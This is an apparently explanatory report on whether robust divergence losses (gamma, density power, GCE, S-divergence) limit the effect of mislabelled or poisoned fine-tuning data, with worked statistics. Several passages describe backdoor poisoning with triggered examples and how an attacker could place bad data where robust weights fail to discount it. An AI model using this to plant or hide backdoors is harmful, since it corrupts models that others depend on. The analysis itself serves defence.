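# Can robust divergence losses limit the effect of poisoned or mislabelled fine-tuning data?

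## What is bad fine-tuning data, and how do statisticians measure its effect?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or behaviour. A hospital may fine-tune a general image classifier on its own labelled X-rays, and a company may fine-tune a language model on fifty thousand customer questions with answers. Many people handle such datasets, and some of the examples will be wrong. Most of these are honest mistakes, but somebody may have planted a few to change the finished model.

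Robust statistics studies how to fit a model to data when an unknown part of the data is bad. Statisticians usually fit a probability model by minimising a divergence, which is a measure of the discrepancy between the data and the model. With some divergences, such as the gamma-divergence, an observation that is very improbable under the fitted model has almost no weight in the result. A network can be trained on a loss derived from such a divergence. Whether this limits the shift caused by bad fine-tuning examples depends on the kind of bad example and on how the shift is defined.

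### The standard loss is maximum likelihood

Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy: minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the observed label or, in a language model, to each observed token (a word or piece of a word). Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to label y on input x. Over n examples,

−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) = −(1/n) log Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

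so the parameters that minimise cross-entropy are the ones that make the observed labels jointly most probable. That is maximum likelihood. Now let ĝᵢ be the distribution that puts all its mass on the label observed for example i. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to ĝᵢ is

Σ ĝᵢ(u) log [ĝᵢ(u) / p(u | xᵢ; θ)] = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where the sum runs over the possible labels u and only the observed one contributes. Cross-entropy is therefore the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data and the model. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, start from this identity to build a robust classifier: if ordinary training is already the minimisation of one divergence, nothing prevents the use of another.

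Maximum likelihood treats every observation as genuine. An example to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and an example with probability one in a million adds 13.8. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label frequencies in the training distribution, including the errors. If 5% of X-rays of a certain kind are labelled with the same wrong diagnosis, the best-fitting model gives that diagnosis a probability of 5%.

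### Mistakes and attacks

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by error. In its simplest form, uniform noise, each label is wrong with the same probability η, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others. With J classes and an input whose correct label is certain, the correct label appears with frequency 1 − η and each wrong one with frequency η/(J − 1). With ten classes and η = 0.4, the correct label appears 60% of the time and each wrong label 4.4%, so a classifier that reproduces these frequencies still predicts correctly. This holds until η reaches 1 − 1/J, here 90%, where the labels carry no information.

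Real annotators seldom make mistakes so evenly. In class-dependent noise, the error rate and the most common wrong label vary with the true class. For example, people label wolves as huskies far more often than as teapots. If 40% of the wolves are labelled "husky", the correct label leads by only 60 to 40, and if that share passes one half, the model's prediction for wolves changes to "husky". The noise may also depend on the input itself, because blurred pictures and hard questions attract more mistakes. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, call contamination heterogeneous when its proportion varies with the input, and treat it as a harder problem than the homogeneous case. A dataset with 1% wrong labels overall may contain a small group of inputs on which every label is wrong.

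In data poisoning, someone inserts or alters training examples to change the trained model. If the attacker only wants the model to do worse, the result resembles heavy label noise. An attacker may instead want a specific change, such as making a spam filter pass one sender's mail. This attacker has good reason to leave the model's other behaviour alone, because a general loss of accuracy would draw attention. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase.

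Suppose a fine-tuning set holds 100,000 examples, and 200 of them pair an odd phrase with the response an attacker wants. Only 0.2% of the data is bad. But if the phrase occurs nowhere else, every example that contains it is bad, and no clean example pairs it with a different response.

### Three meanings of "shift"

Statisticians mostly measure the distance between the parameters fitted with the bad data and those fitted without it. This works when the parameter is itself the quantity of interest, such as an average income. But it is a poor measure of the effect on a neural network, because reordering the hidden units of a layer moves the parameter vector a long way without changing any output. Jana and Ghosh therefore define the target of their estimator only up to such symmetries.

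Accuracy on clean test data is closer to what a user cares about, and it is a sensible measure of the harm from label noise or general sabotage. It is nearly useless for detecting the harm from a backdoor, which is designed to leave clean accuracy unchanged. That harm has to be measured on chosen inputs, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Most of the classical theory is about parameters, and a theorem about parameters does not automatically imply one about attack success.

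### The contamination model

To reason about bad data in general, statisticians suppose that the training examples come from a mixture,

(1 − ε)G + εH,

where G is the clean distribution, H is the distribution of the bad data and ε is the contamination proportion. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, use this mixture under the name of Peter Huber, a founder of the field. It asks for very little. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, a set of course slides, stresses that the analyst neither models the process that generates the outliers nor knows their proportion in advance.

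For fine-tuning data, G and H are distributions over pairs of input and label. If g(x) and h(x) are the densities of the inputs under each, the contamination proportion among examples with input x is

ε(x) = εh(x) / [(1 − ε)g(x) + εh(x)].

Uniform label noise does not change the inputs, so h equals g and ε(x) equals ε everywhere. In the backdoor example, g is zero on triggered inputs, so ε(x) equals 1 there however small ε is.

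Proofs about the effect of bad data have to restrict ε or H, and the main tools do this differently. The influence function lets ε shrink to zero. The breakdown point keeps ε at a fixed size and allows H to be as bad as possible. Kanamori and Fujisawa also allow a sizeable ε, but they assume that H lies mostly where the correct model gives a probability close to zero. Much of the theory of the gamma-divergence depends on this assumption, which is called tail contamination.

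### One bad value among ten

Rousseeuw illustrates the classical measures with the natural logarithms of ten annual incomes in dollars:

9.52, 9.68, 9.91, 9.92, 9.96, 9.99, 10.08, 10.16, 10.47, 15.21.

Nine of the ten values look like draws from a normal distribution, and the tenth is an income of about four million dollars. The task is to estimate the centre of the nine without knowing which value to leave out.

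The mean goes from 9.97 to 10.49 when the tenth value comes in, which puts it above every one of the nine ordinary incomes. The median barely moves. Between and beyond these two lie the M-estimators, a family that generalises maximum likelihood. An M-estimate μ solves

Σ ψ((xᵢ − μ)/s) = 0,

where s is a robust estimate of the spread and the function ψ sets how hard an observation at a given distance pulls on the estimate. For the mean, ψ(r) = r, so the pull grows with distance without limit. For the median only the side counts, and ψ(r) is +1 or −1. Huber's estimator follows the mean up to a distance b and then holds the pull constant at b. Tukey's bisquare has ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² up to a distance c and exactly zero beyond it.

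| Estimator | Nine values | All ten | Largest influence | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.97 | 10.49 | unbounded | 0% | 100% |
| Median | 9.96 | 9.98 | 1.25 | 50% | 64% |
| Huber, b = 1.5 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 1.73 | 50% | 96.5% |
| Bisquare, c = 4.68 | 9.96 | 9.96 | 1.77 | 50% | 95% |

The same estimators can be read as weighted means, in which an observation at distance r has weight ψ(r)/r. Rousseeuw's median-based measure of spread is 0.22 for the ten values, so the large income lies almost 24 spreads from the centre. Huber's estimator gives it a weight of about 6%, and the bisquare gives it zero. If the outlier moves out to 115.21, the mean doubles to 20.49, while the other three estimates do not change.

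The example also shows why the usual rule for deleting outliers, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, can fail. The large income pulls the mean towards itself and raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean and is not flagged. Its distance from the median, divided by a robust measure of spread, is 31. Statisticians call this failure masking, and it can affect any filter that screens fine-tuning data with a model fitted to the same data.

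The last three columns of the table need definitions. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate moves when an infinitesimal share of bad data arrives at a given point. If T(G) is the value of the estimator on the distribution G, and Δₓ is the distribution with all its mass at x, then

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)G + εΔₓ) − T(G)] / ε as ε goes to 0.

For the mean, the influence of a point x is x minus the mean of G. For an M-estimator of a centre, with the spread treated as known, it is ψ(x) divided by the average slope of ψ under G, so the influence has the same shape as ψ. The "largest influence" column gives the maximum absolute value of the influence when G is the standard normal distribution.

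An estimator or loss is redescending when its influence function returns to zero for sufficiently improbable data. The bisquare is redescending, but Huber's estimator is not. Their maximum influences in the table are still almost equal, with the bisquare's slightly higher. The bisquare's influence peaks at about 2.1 standard deviations and then falls. A redescending estimator therefore does not necessarily reduce the worst influence a single point can exert. Here it only moves the worst point inward, from remote outliers to moderately surprising values. Random gross errors rarely fall in that range, but someone who knows the estimator can choose points that do.

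The breakdown point is the smallest proportion of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far, or to the edge of its range. For the mean of ten values it is one tenth, because replacing one value is enough, and it falls towards zero as the sample grows. For the median of ten values it is one half, because after four replacements the two middle values still lie within the range of the untouched data. No sensible estimator of a centre can do better than about 50%, because beyond that the bad data are the majority and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from the good data.

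Efficiency is the precision of a robust estimator on clean data compared with maximum likelihood. On clean normal data the median has an efficiency of 64%, which means it is as precise as a mean of 64% as many values. Huber's estimator and the bisquare have efficiencies of 96.5% and 95%. Lowering the bisquare's c to 3.14 makes it stricter but reduces its efficiency to 80%.

### Local and global measures

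The influence function is a derivative at ε = 0, so it describes the effect of a small share of bad data and may mislead about a large one. Rousseeuw connects it to the breakdown point through a curve that plots the greatest bias a share ε of bad data can cause. The curve's slope at the origin equals the largest influence, and the curve rises to infinity at the breakdown point.

For the median of a standard normal distribution, the curve is Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching normal quantile. At 10% contamination the worst bias is 0.14 standard deviations, close to the 0.125 that the influence function predicts. At 40% the worst bias is 0.97, while the influence function predicts 0.50. At 49% the median can be off by about two standard deviations even though it has not broken down.

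An estimator's influence function does not determine its breakdown point, or vice versa. The 25%-trimmed mean, which drops a quarter of the values at each end and averages the rest, has the same influence function at the normal distribution as a Huber estimator with b = 0.674, but their breakdown points are 25% and 50%, respectively. A mean that trims only 1% at each end still has bounded influence, but slightly more than 1% of bad data can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

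The discrepancy also runs the other way, and Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, supply the standard example. They smooth the data and the model in the same manner, by replacing each point with a narrow bump of width h, and then choose the parameters that bring the two smoothed densities closest under some measure of disparity. Everything turns on the relative excess of data at a point,

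δ(x) = (data density − model density) / model density,

which is huge where observations turn up that the model hardly allows. Each disparity passes δ through its own function A(δ) before it enters the equation for the estimate. For maximum likelihood A(δ) = δ. For the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities, A(δ) = 2(√(1 + δ) − 1), so an excess of 10,000 counts as 198.

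All these functions have the same value and slope at δ = 0. An infinitesimal amount of contamination produces an infinitesimal δ, where only the slope matters, so all the estimators have the same influence function at the model. For the centre of a normal distribution, this is the influence function of the mean, which is unbounded, so none of the estimators is robust when judged by the influence function alone.

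Basu and Lindsay then drew 50 samples of 50 values from a standard normal distribution and replaced five values in each sample with the number 3. The influence function predicts a bias of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 for every estimator in the family. The measured bias was 0.306 for maximum likelihood, but for the minimum Hellinger estimator it was 0.214 with h = 0.5 and 0.114 with h = 0.1. On clean data, the Hellinger estimator's standard deviation was 0.146 and 0.148 for those two settings, only slightly above the mean's 0.144. A Huber estimator tuned to reduce the bias to 0.135 had a standard deviation of 0.172 on clean data.

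They also moved the bad value outward from 3 to 12. The bias of the mean grows in proportion to the distance, but the Hellinger estimator's bias shrank. The bad value still had a fair amount of effect at three standard deviations, but by the time it had reached 7, the average Hellinger estimate was practically the same as on the clean samples. This is a small simulation with one unknown parameter, though its pattern is relevant to the rest of this report.

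Their second-order calculation shows that the influence function can be limited to small amounts of contamination. They add a term proportional to ε² to the one proportional to ε, and for the Hellinger distance the two have opposite signs. With their tabulated values for h = 0.5, the terms cancel at a contamination of roughly 6% when the bad value is 3, and roughly 0.03% when it is 4.5. Past such proportions, neither the influence function nor the two-term expansion describes the estimator. Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, concluded that the influence curve "poorly measures" the robustness of minimum Hellinger estimation, and proved a 50% breakdown result for estimators of this type that keep full first-order efficiency.

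The breakdown point captures only total failure, which a poisoner rarely needs, so it is not simply the better measure. The attacker with 200 triggered examples would be satisfied if the model still worked normally on inputs without the trigger.

Failure is also hard to define for a classifier. In *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) say an estimate breaks down when it reaches the boundary of the parameter's range, so an estimate of spread can break down at zero as well as at infinity. For a classifier, the natural analogue is a probability forced to 0 or 1. But the breakdown theorems assume that bad data can move to where the clean distribution and the model have practically no mass. Roy and colleagues (2026) note that discrete data allow this when the set of possible values is infinite, but bad labels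 drawn from a list of ten cannot move away like this.

### Cross-entropy already has a ceiling

It is tempting to put cross-entropy in the place of the mean in the income example, since both are maximum likelihood. The comparison is wrong in one important respect. A classifier's last layer produces a score zⱼ for each label, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ). Differentiate −log p(y) with respect to the scores and the result is

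p(y) − 1 for the observed label y, and pⱼ for every other label j.

No component of the gradient can exceed 1 in size. An example whose label has probability 0.5 produces a gradient of size 0.5 on that label's score. At probability 0.01 the size is 0.99, and at one in a million it is still just under 1. The loss has no upper limit, but it grows only linearly in the gap between the scores, much as Huber's loss grows linearly in the distance. Cross-entropy therefore behaves like Huber's estimator in the output scores, and not like the mean.

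So a new loss that only caps the pull of a bad label would add little. A redescending loss also shrinks that pull towards zero as the observed label becomes less probable under the model. Losses built on the gamma-divergence do this by weighting each example by the model's probability for the observed label, raised to a power. The difference matters when there are many bad examples, because 200 examples that each pull with a force near 1 in the same direction, with no examples pulling the other way, will move a network until it fits them.

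The ceiling applies to the scores, not to the parameters. By the chain rule, an example's pull on the parameters is its pull on each score times the gradient of that score with respect to the parameters, which depends on the input. In a small worked example with one input feature, Jana and Ghosh find that the gradient stays bounded for a network with a tanh hidden layer, but grows linearly with the input for a single-layer network and for one with ReLU units (which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged). Someone who can write the inputs as well as the labels can therefore use the inputs to increase an example's pull on the parameters, despite any limit on the label side, unless the example's weight falls fast enough to compensate.

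Because the bisquare returns to zero, its equation can have several solutions, whereas Huber's has only one. In the example of the ten incomes, with c = 4.68 and a spread of 0.22, any value more than about 1.03 from the current estimate has no weight. An estimate that starts at 15.21, the value for the four-million-dollar income, therefore stays there, because that income has full weight and the nine ordinary ones have none. Rousseeuw's algorithm avoids this by starting from the median. Fine-tuning starts from the already trained model, so examples to which that model assigns very low probability begin with almost no weight, whether they are poisoned or contain exactly the new behaviour that the developer is trying to teach.

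## How does the gamma-divergence discount data the model finds improbable?

The bisquare weights each observation by its distance from a centre. A general probability model may have no centre, but it gives every observation a probability, or a density if the data are continuous, which can replace the distance. The gamma-divergence and the density power divergence both lead to estimators that weight an observation x by f(x) raised to a small positive power, where f(x) is the probability or density that a model with parameters θ gives to x. If the power is 0.5, an observation with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.95, and one with probability one in a million has a weight of 0.001. With a power of 0.1, the second weight is 0.25. With a power of zero, all the weights equal 1 and the estimator is maximum likelihood.

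### Two divergences with the same weight

Basu and colleagues introduced the density power divergence in 1998. Let m be the density of the data, bad observations included. The divergence is

∫ [f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) m f^β + (1/β) m^(1+β)] dx,

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. The last term does not contain the model, so it plays no part in the fit. The middle term contains the average of f^β over the data, which a sample supplies directly, without the smoothing that Basu and Lindsay needed for the Hellinger distance.

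In 2001 Jones and colleagues put the same integrals under logarithms, as Kuchibhotla, Mukherjee and Basu (2017) recount in *Statistical Inference based on Bridge Divergences*. A rescaled version is the gamma-divergence, which Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008) studied in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination*. It starts from a cross-entropy,

d(m, f) = −(1/γ) log ∫ m f^γ dx + (1/(1+γ)) log ∫ f^(1+γ) dx,

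and the divergence itself is d(m, f) − d(m, m). The first term falls as the model gives more density to the observed data. The second rises when the model concentrates its density on a few values. As γ goes to zero, the whole expression becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and so does the density power divergence as β goes to zero.

Because of its logarithms, the gamma-divergence does not change when m or f is multiplied by a constant, and this holds for every γ. The density power divergence lacks this property. Eguchi (2024) points out in *Minimum Gamma Divergence for Regression and Classification Problems* that when γ = 1, the gamma-divergence is minus the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between the two densities, treated as vectors, and changing a vector's length does not change that angle.

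### From the loss to the weights

To fit the model, replace the integral against m with an average over the n observations and find the θ at which the derivative is zero. The derivative of f^γ is γ f^γ u, where u = ∇ log f is the score, the pull of a single observation on the parameters. Maximum likelihood solves Σ u(xᵢ) = 0. For the gamma-divergence the equation is

Σ wᵢ u(xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+γ) u dx / ∫ f^(1+γ) dx, where wᵢ = f(xᵢ)^γ / Σ f(xⱼ)^γ.

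The left side is a weighted average of the scores, with weights that add up to one. The right side is the value this average would have if all the data came from the model. The right side is needed because the weights also discount good observations in the tails. With a normal distribution, for instance, weighting by f^γ shrinks the variance from σ² to σ²/(1+γ), and the right side corrects for exactly this factor.

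The equation for the density power divergence is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)^β u(xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+β) u dx.

It has the same kind of weight but does not divide by the total.

Since the weights depend on θ, software has to solve these equations by repetition. Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016), in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*, give a procedure that computes the weights from the current parameters, fits a weighted likelihood with a correction term, and starts again. They prove that the loss never rises from one round to the next. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, a round consists of

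μ = Σ wᵢ xᵢ and σ² = (1+γ) Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − μ)².

For the ten log incomes with γ = 0.5, the rounds start from the median and the robust spread of 0.22 and converge to a centre of 9.96 and a spread of 0.24. The four-million-dollar income ends up with a weight below 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Why the share of bad data need not be small

The latent bias is the gap between the parameter that an estimator targets under contamination and the one it would target on clean data. Fujisawa and Eguchi's argument for a small latent bias takes only a few lines. Suppose that the clean density g belongs to the model, and that the data have density m = (1 − ε)g + εh, where h is the density of the bad data. Then

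∫ m f^γ dx = (1 − ε) ∫ g f^γ dx + εν(θ), where ν(θ) = ∫ h f^γ dx.

The quantity ν(θ) is the average of f^γ over the bad data. Put this into the cross-entropy and take the factor 1 − ε out of the logarithm:

d(m, f) = d(g, f) − (1/γ) log(1 − ε) − (1/γ) log[1 + εν(θ) / ((1 − ε) ∫ g f^γ dx)].

The derivation so far is exact. Under tail contamination, ν(θ) is close to zero when θ is near the correct value, so the last term is negligible, leaving the clean objective plus a constant. With 40% bad data and γ = 0.5, the constant raises the whole curve by 1.02 without moving its lowest point.

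These steps don't require ε to be small. Fujisawa (2019), *Robust Statistics via Gamma-Divergence*, contrasts this with theory based on influence functions, which assumes that outliers are few and makes little use of how far out they lie. The gamma argument depends on that distance and needs no assumption about the number of outliers. He regards this work as solving a problem that had been open in robust statistics for more than 25 years.

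Since d(m, f) and d(g, f) differ by nearly a constant, the divergence from m to any model f near the correct one is approximately the divergence from m to g plus the divergence from g to f. Fujisawa and Eguchi compare this to Pythagoras' theorem. The divergence from m to g is fixed, so fitting the model to the contaminated data brings it close to the clean distribution. The estimate loses some precision because the bad observations contribute nothing. If they lie far enough out, its variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), as it would if they had been deleted.

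For the density power divergence the argument breaks down, as Kanamori and Fujisawa show. If ν is zero, the part that depends on the model is

∫ f^(1+β) dx − (1 + 1/β)(1 − ε) ∫ g f^β dx.

The factor 1 − ε multiplies only one of the two terms, and without a logarithm it cannot be separated out as an additive constant. In effect, the procedure fits a density of total area 1 to a curve of area 1 − ε, so the best fit can differ from g even when the bad data have no weight. Fujisawa (2013), in *Normalized estimating equation for robust parameter estimation*, reached the same conclusion from the estimating equations, showing that with a sizeable share of outliers, the latent bias can be close to zero only if the weights are normalised.

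### Plausible bad data keep their pull

The simplest case in which to see the limits of this result is a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. The score is x − μ, so at μ = 0 an observation pulls in proportion to x exp(−γx²/2). The right side of the estimating equation is zero by symmetry. Dividing the pull by its average slope under the clean distribution, which is (1+γ)^(−3/2), gives the influence function:

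IF(x) = (1+γ)^(3/2) x exp(−γx²/2).

An observation's influence on the estimate rises at first with its distance x from the mean, measured in standard deviations, peaks at x = 1/√γ and then falls back to zero, so the estimator is redescending. On clean data, the estimator's variance is (1+γ)³/(1+2γ)^(3/2) times that of the sample mean. Nakagawa and Shimizu (2026) obtain the same factor for the drift of a process that moves randomly through time in *Robust estimation via γ-divergence for diffusion processes*.

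| γ | Influence peaks at x = | Largest influence | Influence at x = 3 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | no peak | unbounded | 3.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 84% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 65% |

At γ = 0.2 the largest influence and the efficiency are almost the same as those of the bisquare. At γ = 0.5 an observation at x = 10 has an influence of about 3 in ten billion, but one at x = 1.41 has an influence of 1.58, compared with 1.41 on the ordinary mean. At this γ, any bad value within about 1.56 standard deviations of the centre shifts the robust estimate more than it shifts the mean, because the weights also weaken the good observations in the tails, which would otherwise help to hold the estimate in place. A larger γ does not help, because the maximum influence is lowest at γ = 0.5 and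 rises beyond it, while the efficiency continues to fall.

For this model the latent bias is also easy to compute at any ε. Let 30% of the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean is a distance α from the clean mean. *Robust and sparse Gaussian graphical modeling under cell-wise contamination* (2018) uses this example to show when tail contamination holds, because ν(θ) falls off like exp(−c(α − θ)²), where c depends on γ and is 1/6 for γ = 0.5. The second column of the table compares ν with the same average for clean data, both at the correct mean.

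| Centre of the bad data | ν relative to clean data | Bias of the mean | Bias of the gamma estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

In the last two rows, the gamma-divergence limits the effect of the bad data as the theory predicts, at a contamination level that would badly distort the mean. In the first row, it makes almost no difference. Bad data centred one standard deviation away are about as probable under the correct model as good data, so a weight based on probability cannot separate them. Someone who can choose the values and wants to shift the estimate would put them about two standard deviations out.

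Simulations often test only the favourable case, in which outliers lie far from the ordinary data. Kawashima and Fujisawa report that their method did best among the robust regressions they compared on data with 10% and 30% outliers. The ordinary noise in those data had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outliers' errors were centred on 20, which is forty standard deviations away. At that distance, the tail-contamination assumption holds almost perfectly.

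### When the spread is unknown as well

For the normal mean with known variance, the two divergences give the same estimate at the same exponent. Moving a normal curve sideways does not change its height or width, so ∫ f^(1+γ) dx is constant and the right sides of both estimating equations are zero. The gamma equation divides its weights by their total, but that total now cancels, and both equations become Σ f(xᵢ)^γ (xᵢ − μ) = 0. The spread is fixed here, so the fit cannot change it to suit the area beneath the clean curve.

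Once the spread is a parameter too, the two estimates separate. For a standard normal distribution and an exponent of 0.5, an infinitely remote observation has an influence of 1/3 on the density power estimate of the standard deviation. On the gamma estimate it has none. Suppose a share ε of the data lies so far out that its weight is practically zero. The gamma estimate of the standard deviation remains 1. The density power estimate is 1.04 at 10% contamination, 1.16 at 30% and 1.26 at 40%. (The influence function would predict 1.13 for the last of these.)

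In the income example, adding the tenth value raises the density power estimate of the spread from 0.24 to 0.25 and does not visibly change the gamma estimate. This difference hardly matters in practice if few data are bad. Nakagawa and Shimizu simulated random processes in which 5% of the observations carried an added error, and the estimates from both divergences moved little. Maximum likelihood did much worse. With 50 observations and a true volatility of 1, its average error in the volatility rose from 0.24 without outliers to 1.04 with the milder kind of outlier they tried.

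Robust estimates of the spread also lose efficiency. Nakagawa and Shimizu's variance formula gives an efficiency of about 71% for the standard deviation at γ = 0.5, compared with 84% for the mean. The standard deviation loses more because the weights suppress the tails, which contain much of the information about a distribution's width.

### A second solution at the bad data

The latent-bias argument is local because it compares the two objectives only where ν(θ) is small. If some parameter value makes the bad data probable, ν(θ) is not small there, and the loss may have another minimum nearby. The argument so far does not guarantee that this minimum is higher than the one where ν(θ) is small.

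When the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance, the loss has a second minimum near any tight, distant cluster of bad values. If the cluster has the same spread as the clean data, this minimum becomes the deeper one only when the cluster makes up more than half of the data. Identical copies of a single bad value need a smaller share, because the fitted mean can match them all exactly. Their minimum is deeper once their share of the data, ε, exceeds 1/(1 + √(1+γ)), which is 45% at γ = 0.5 and 41% at γ = 1. The threshold is lower for data with several coordinates, because the factor √(1+γ) is multiplied in once for each dimension.

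The difficulty is worse if the variance is unknown. When the normal curve is centred on any one observation and σ shrinks, the density at that observation grows without limit, and the gamma loss behaves like (log σ)/(1+γ), which goes to minus infinity. For the ten incomes, the sensible fit at 9.96 is therefore only a local minimum, and the loss is lower for a very narrow curve centred on the four-million-dollar income, or on any of the other nine. The density power loss does not collapse in this way unless enough observations are identical, which at β = 0.5 means more than 27% of them.

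Kuchibhotla and colleagues treat this as a general defect of the gamma-divergence. Jones and colleagues had already noticed a version of it in the exponential model, where an observation very close to zero can create a spurious global minimum, so they slightly preferred the density power divergence. Kuchibhotla and colleagues accept most of Fujisawa and Eguchi's results but add that the good performance usually belongs to a local minimum. The estimator is then a solution of the weighted equation that somebody has to select, rather than the minimiser of a divergence. They warn that the wrong choice "can be disastrous" and give an algorithm for finding a suitable solution.

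They also construct a compromise between the gamma-divergence and the density power divergence, called the bridge density power divergence. It has a second parameter, λ, that sets how far the equation normalises its weights. Setting λ = 0 gives the gamma-divergence and λ = 1 gives the density power divergence. In some of their cases, an intermediate λ did better than either.

A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, so its loss cannot fall to minus infinity, as the normal curve's loss can when the curve's width shrinks toward zero. The classifier's loss can still have several minima.

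### The Hölder family

*Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (Kanamori and Fujisawa, 2013) places both divergences in one family. Kanamori and Fujisawa wanted estimators that do not depend on the units of measurement. If all temperatures change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, the estimated mean should change by the same formula. They prove that only one family within a broad class of scores has this invariance. They named it after Hölder's inequality, which guarantees that its divergences are never negative.

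All its members use the data through a single ratio,

z = ∫ m f^γ dx / ∫ f^(1+γ) dx.

The numerator is the average of f^γ over the data, and the denominator is the average it would have if the data came from the model. A member of the family minimises

φ(z) ∫ f^(1+γ) dx,

where φ is a function with φ(1) = −1 that never goes below −z^(1+γ). The lowest permitted choice, φ(z) = −z^(1+γ), gives the gamma-divergence after a logarithmic change of scale, which does not move the minimum. The straight line φ(z) = γ − (1+γ)z gives the density power divergence.

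That line is the tangent to the gamma curve at z = 1. If the model is correct and the data are clean, z equals 1, and the line and the curve have the same value and slope. If a share ε of the data lies far in the tails, z falls to 1 − ε at the correct parameters, and the two differ. At ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the line is at −0.55 and the curve is at −0.59.

The invariance holds only for shifts and changes of scale. Eguchi notes that the gamma-divergence and the density power divergence, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, depend on the reference measure used to compute densities. Two analysts can therefore give the same person different weights if one fits incomes and the other fits the logarithms of incomes.

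### Why the gamma-divergence cannot estimate ε by itself

Kanamori and Fujisawa try to estimate the proportion of bad data, ε, together with θ by extending the model from f to cf, where the positive number c represents the clean proportion, 1 − ε. When c is below 1, the area under cf is also below 1, so cf can match the clean part of the data and leave the rest unexplained.

Minimising the gamma-divergence cannot estimate the scale c. Replacing f by cf adds −log c to the first term of the cross-entropy and log c to the second. The two cancel, so every value of c fits equally well. This scale invariance removes ε from the loss as well as from the latent-bias argument.

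The density power divergence does depend on c, and under tail contamination it can estimate both quantities. For a given θ, the best c is z, or 1 if z exceeds 1. Substituting this value makes the density power loss a monotone function of the gamma loss wherever z is at most 1. With a free multiplier, the density power divergence therefore gives the gamma estimate of θ and also an estimate of ε. Fujisawa and Eguchi had proved that, under some conditions, only their cross-entropy and its monotone transformations keep the bias small under heavy contamination. The enlarged model is compatible with that theorem because adding the multiplier changes the model and not just the divergence.

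One can fit the model with the gamma-divergence and compute z afterwards. For the ten incomes at γ = 0.5, z is 0.88, so the estimated share of bad values is 12%, compared with a true share of 10%. Kanamori and Fujisawa suggest removing the estimated number of outliers, starting with the observations that have the lowest density under the fitted model.

This estimate, like the fit, relies on the bad data lying in the tail. In the example with 30% bad data, 1 − z is 30% when the bad values are centred ten standard deviations away, but 12% at two standard deviations and 3% at one.

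## What does the loss become for a classifier or a language model?

For a classifier, the observation is a label, and its probability depends on the input. Let pⱼ be the probability that the network gives to label j on a particular input, and p_y the probability it gives to the label recorded in the dataset. Each example adds one of the following amounts to the training loss, with constants left out.

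| Loss | Contribution of one example |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y |
| GCE | (1 − p_y^q) / q |
| Density power | −(1/β) p_y^β + (1/(1+β)) Σ pⱼ^(1+β) |
| Gamma | −(1/γ) p_y^γ / (Σ pⱼ^(1+γ))^(γ/(1+γ)) |
| S-divergence | (1/A) Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1+β)/(AB)) p_y^B |

The last row is Jana and Ghosh's S-divergence loss, which has two parameters, β and λ. In it, A = 1 + λ(1−β) and B = β − λ(1−β), and Jana and Ghosh require both to be positive. The loss includes two of the other losses as special cases. Setting λ = 0 gives the density power loss, apart from a constant factor. Setting β = 0 makes the first sum equal to 1 and leaves generalised cross-entropy (GCE) with q = −λ.

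*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) proposed GCE as a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. GCE becomes cross-entropy as q goes to 0, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p_y, which is half the mean absolute error. At β = 1, the density power loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, known as the Brier score. *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (Hayashi and Eguchi, 2025) points this out for two labels.

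### The weight p^q

Differentiating GCE with respect to the network's parameters gives

∇(1 − p^q)/q = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q ∇(−log p),

where p is the probability of the observed label. This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, the same kind of weight as in the previous section. The next table gives its value for labels of different probability.

| q | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Hardest pull at p = | Pull there |
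|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
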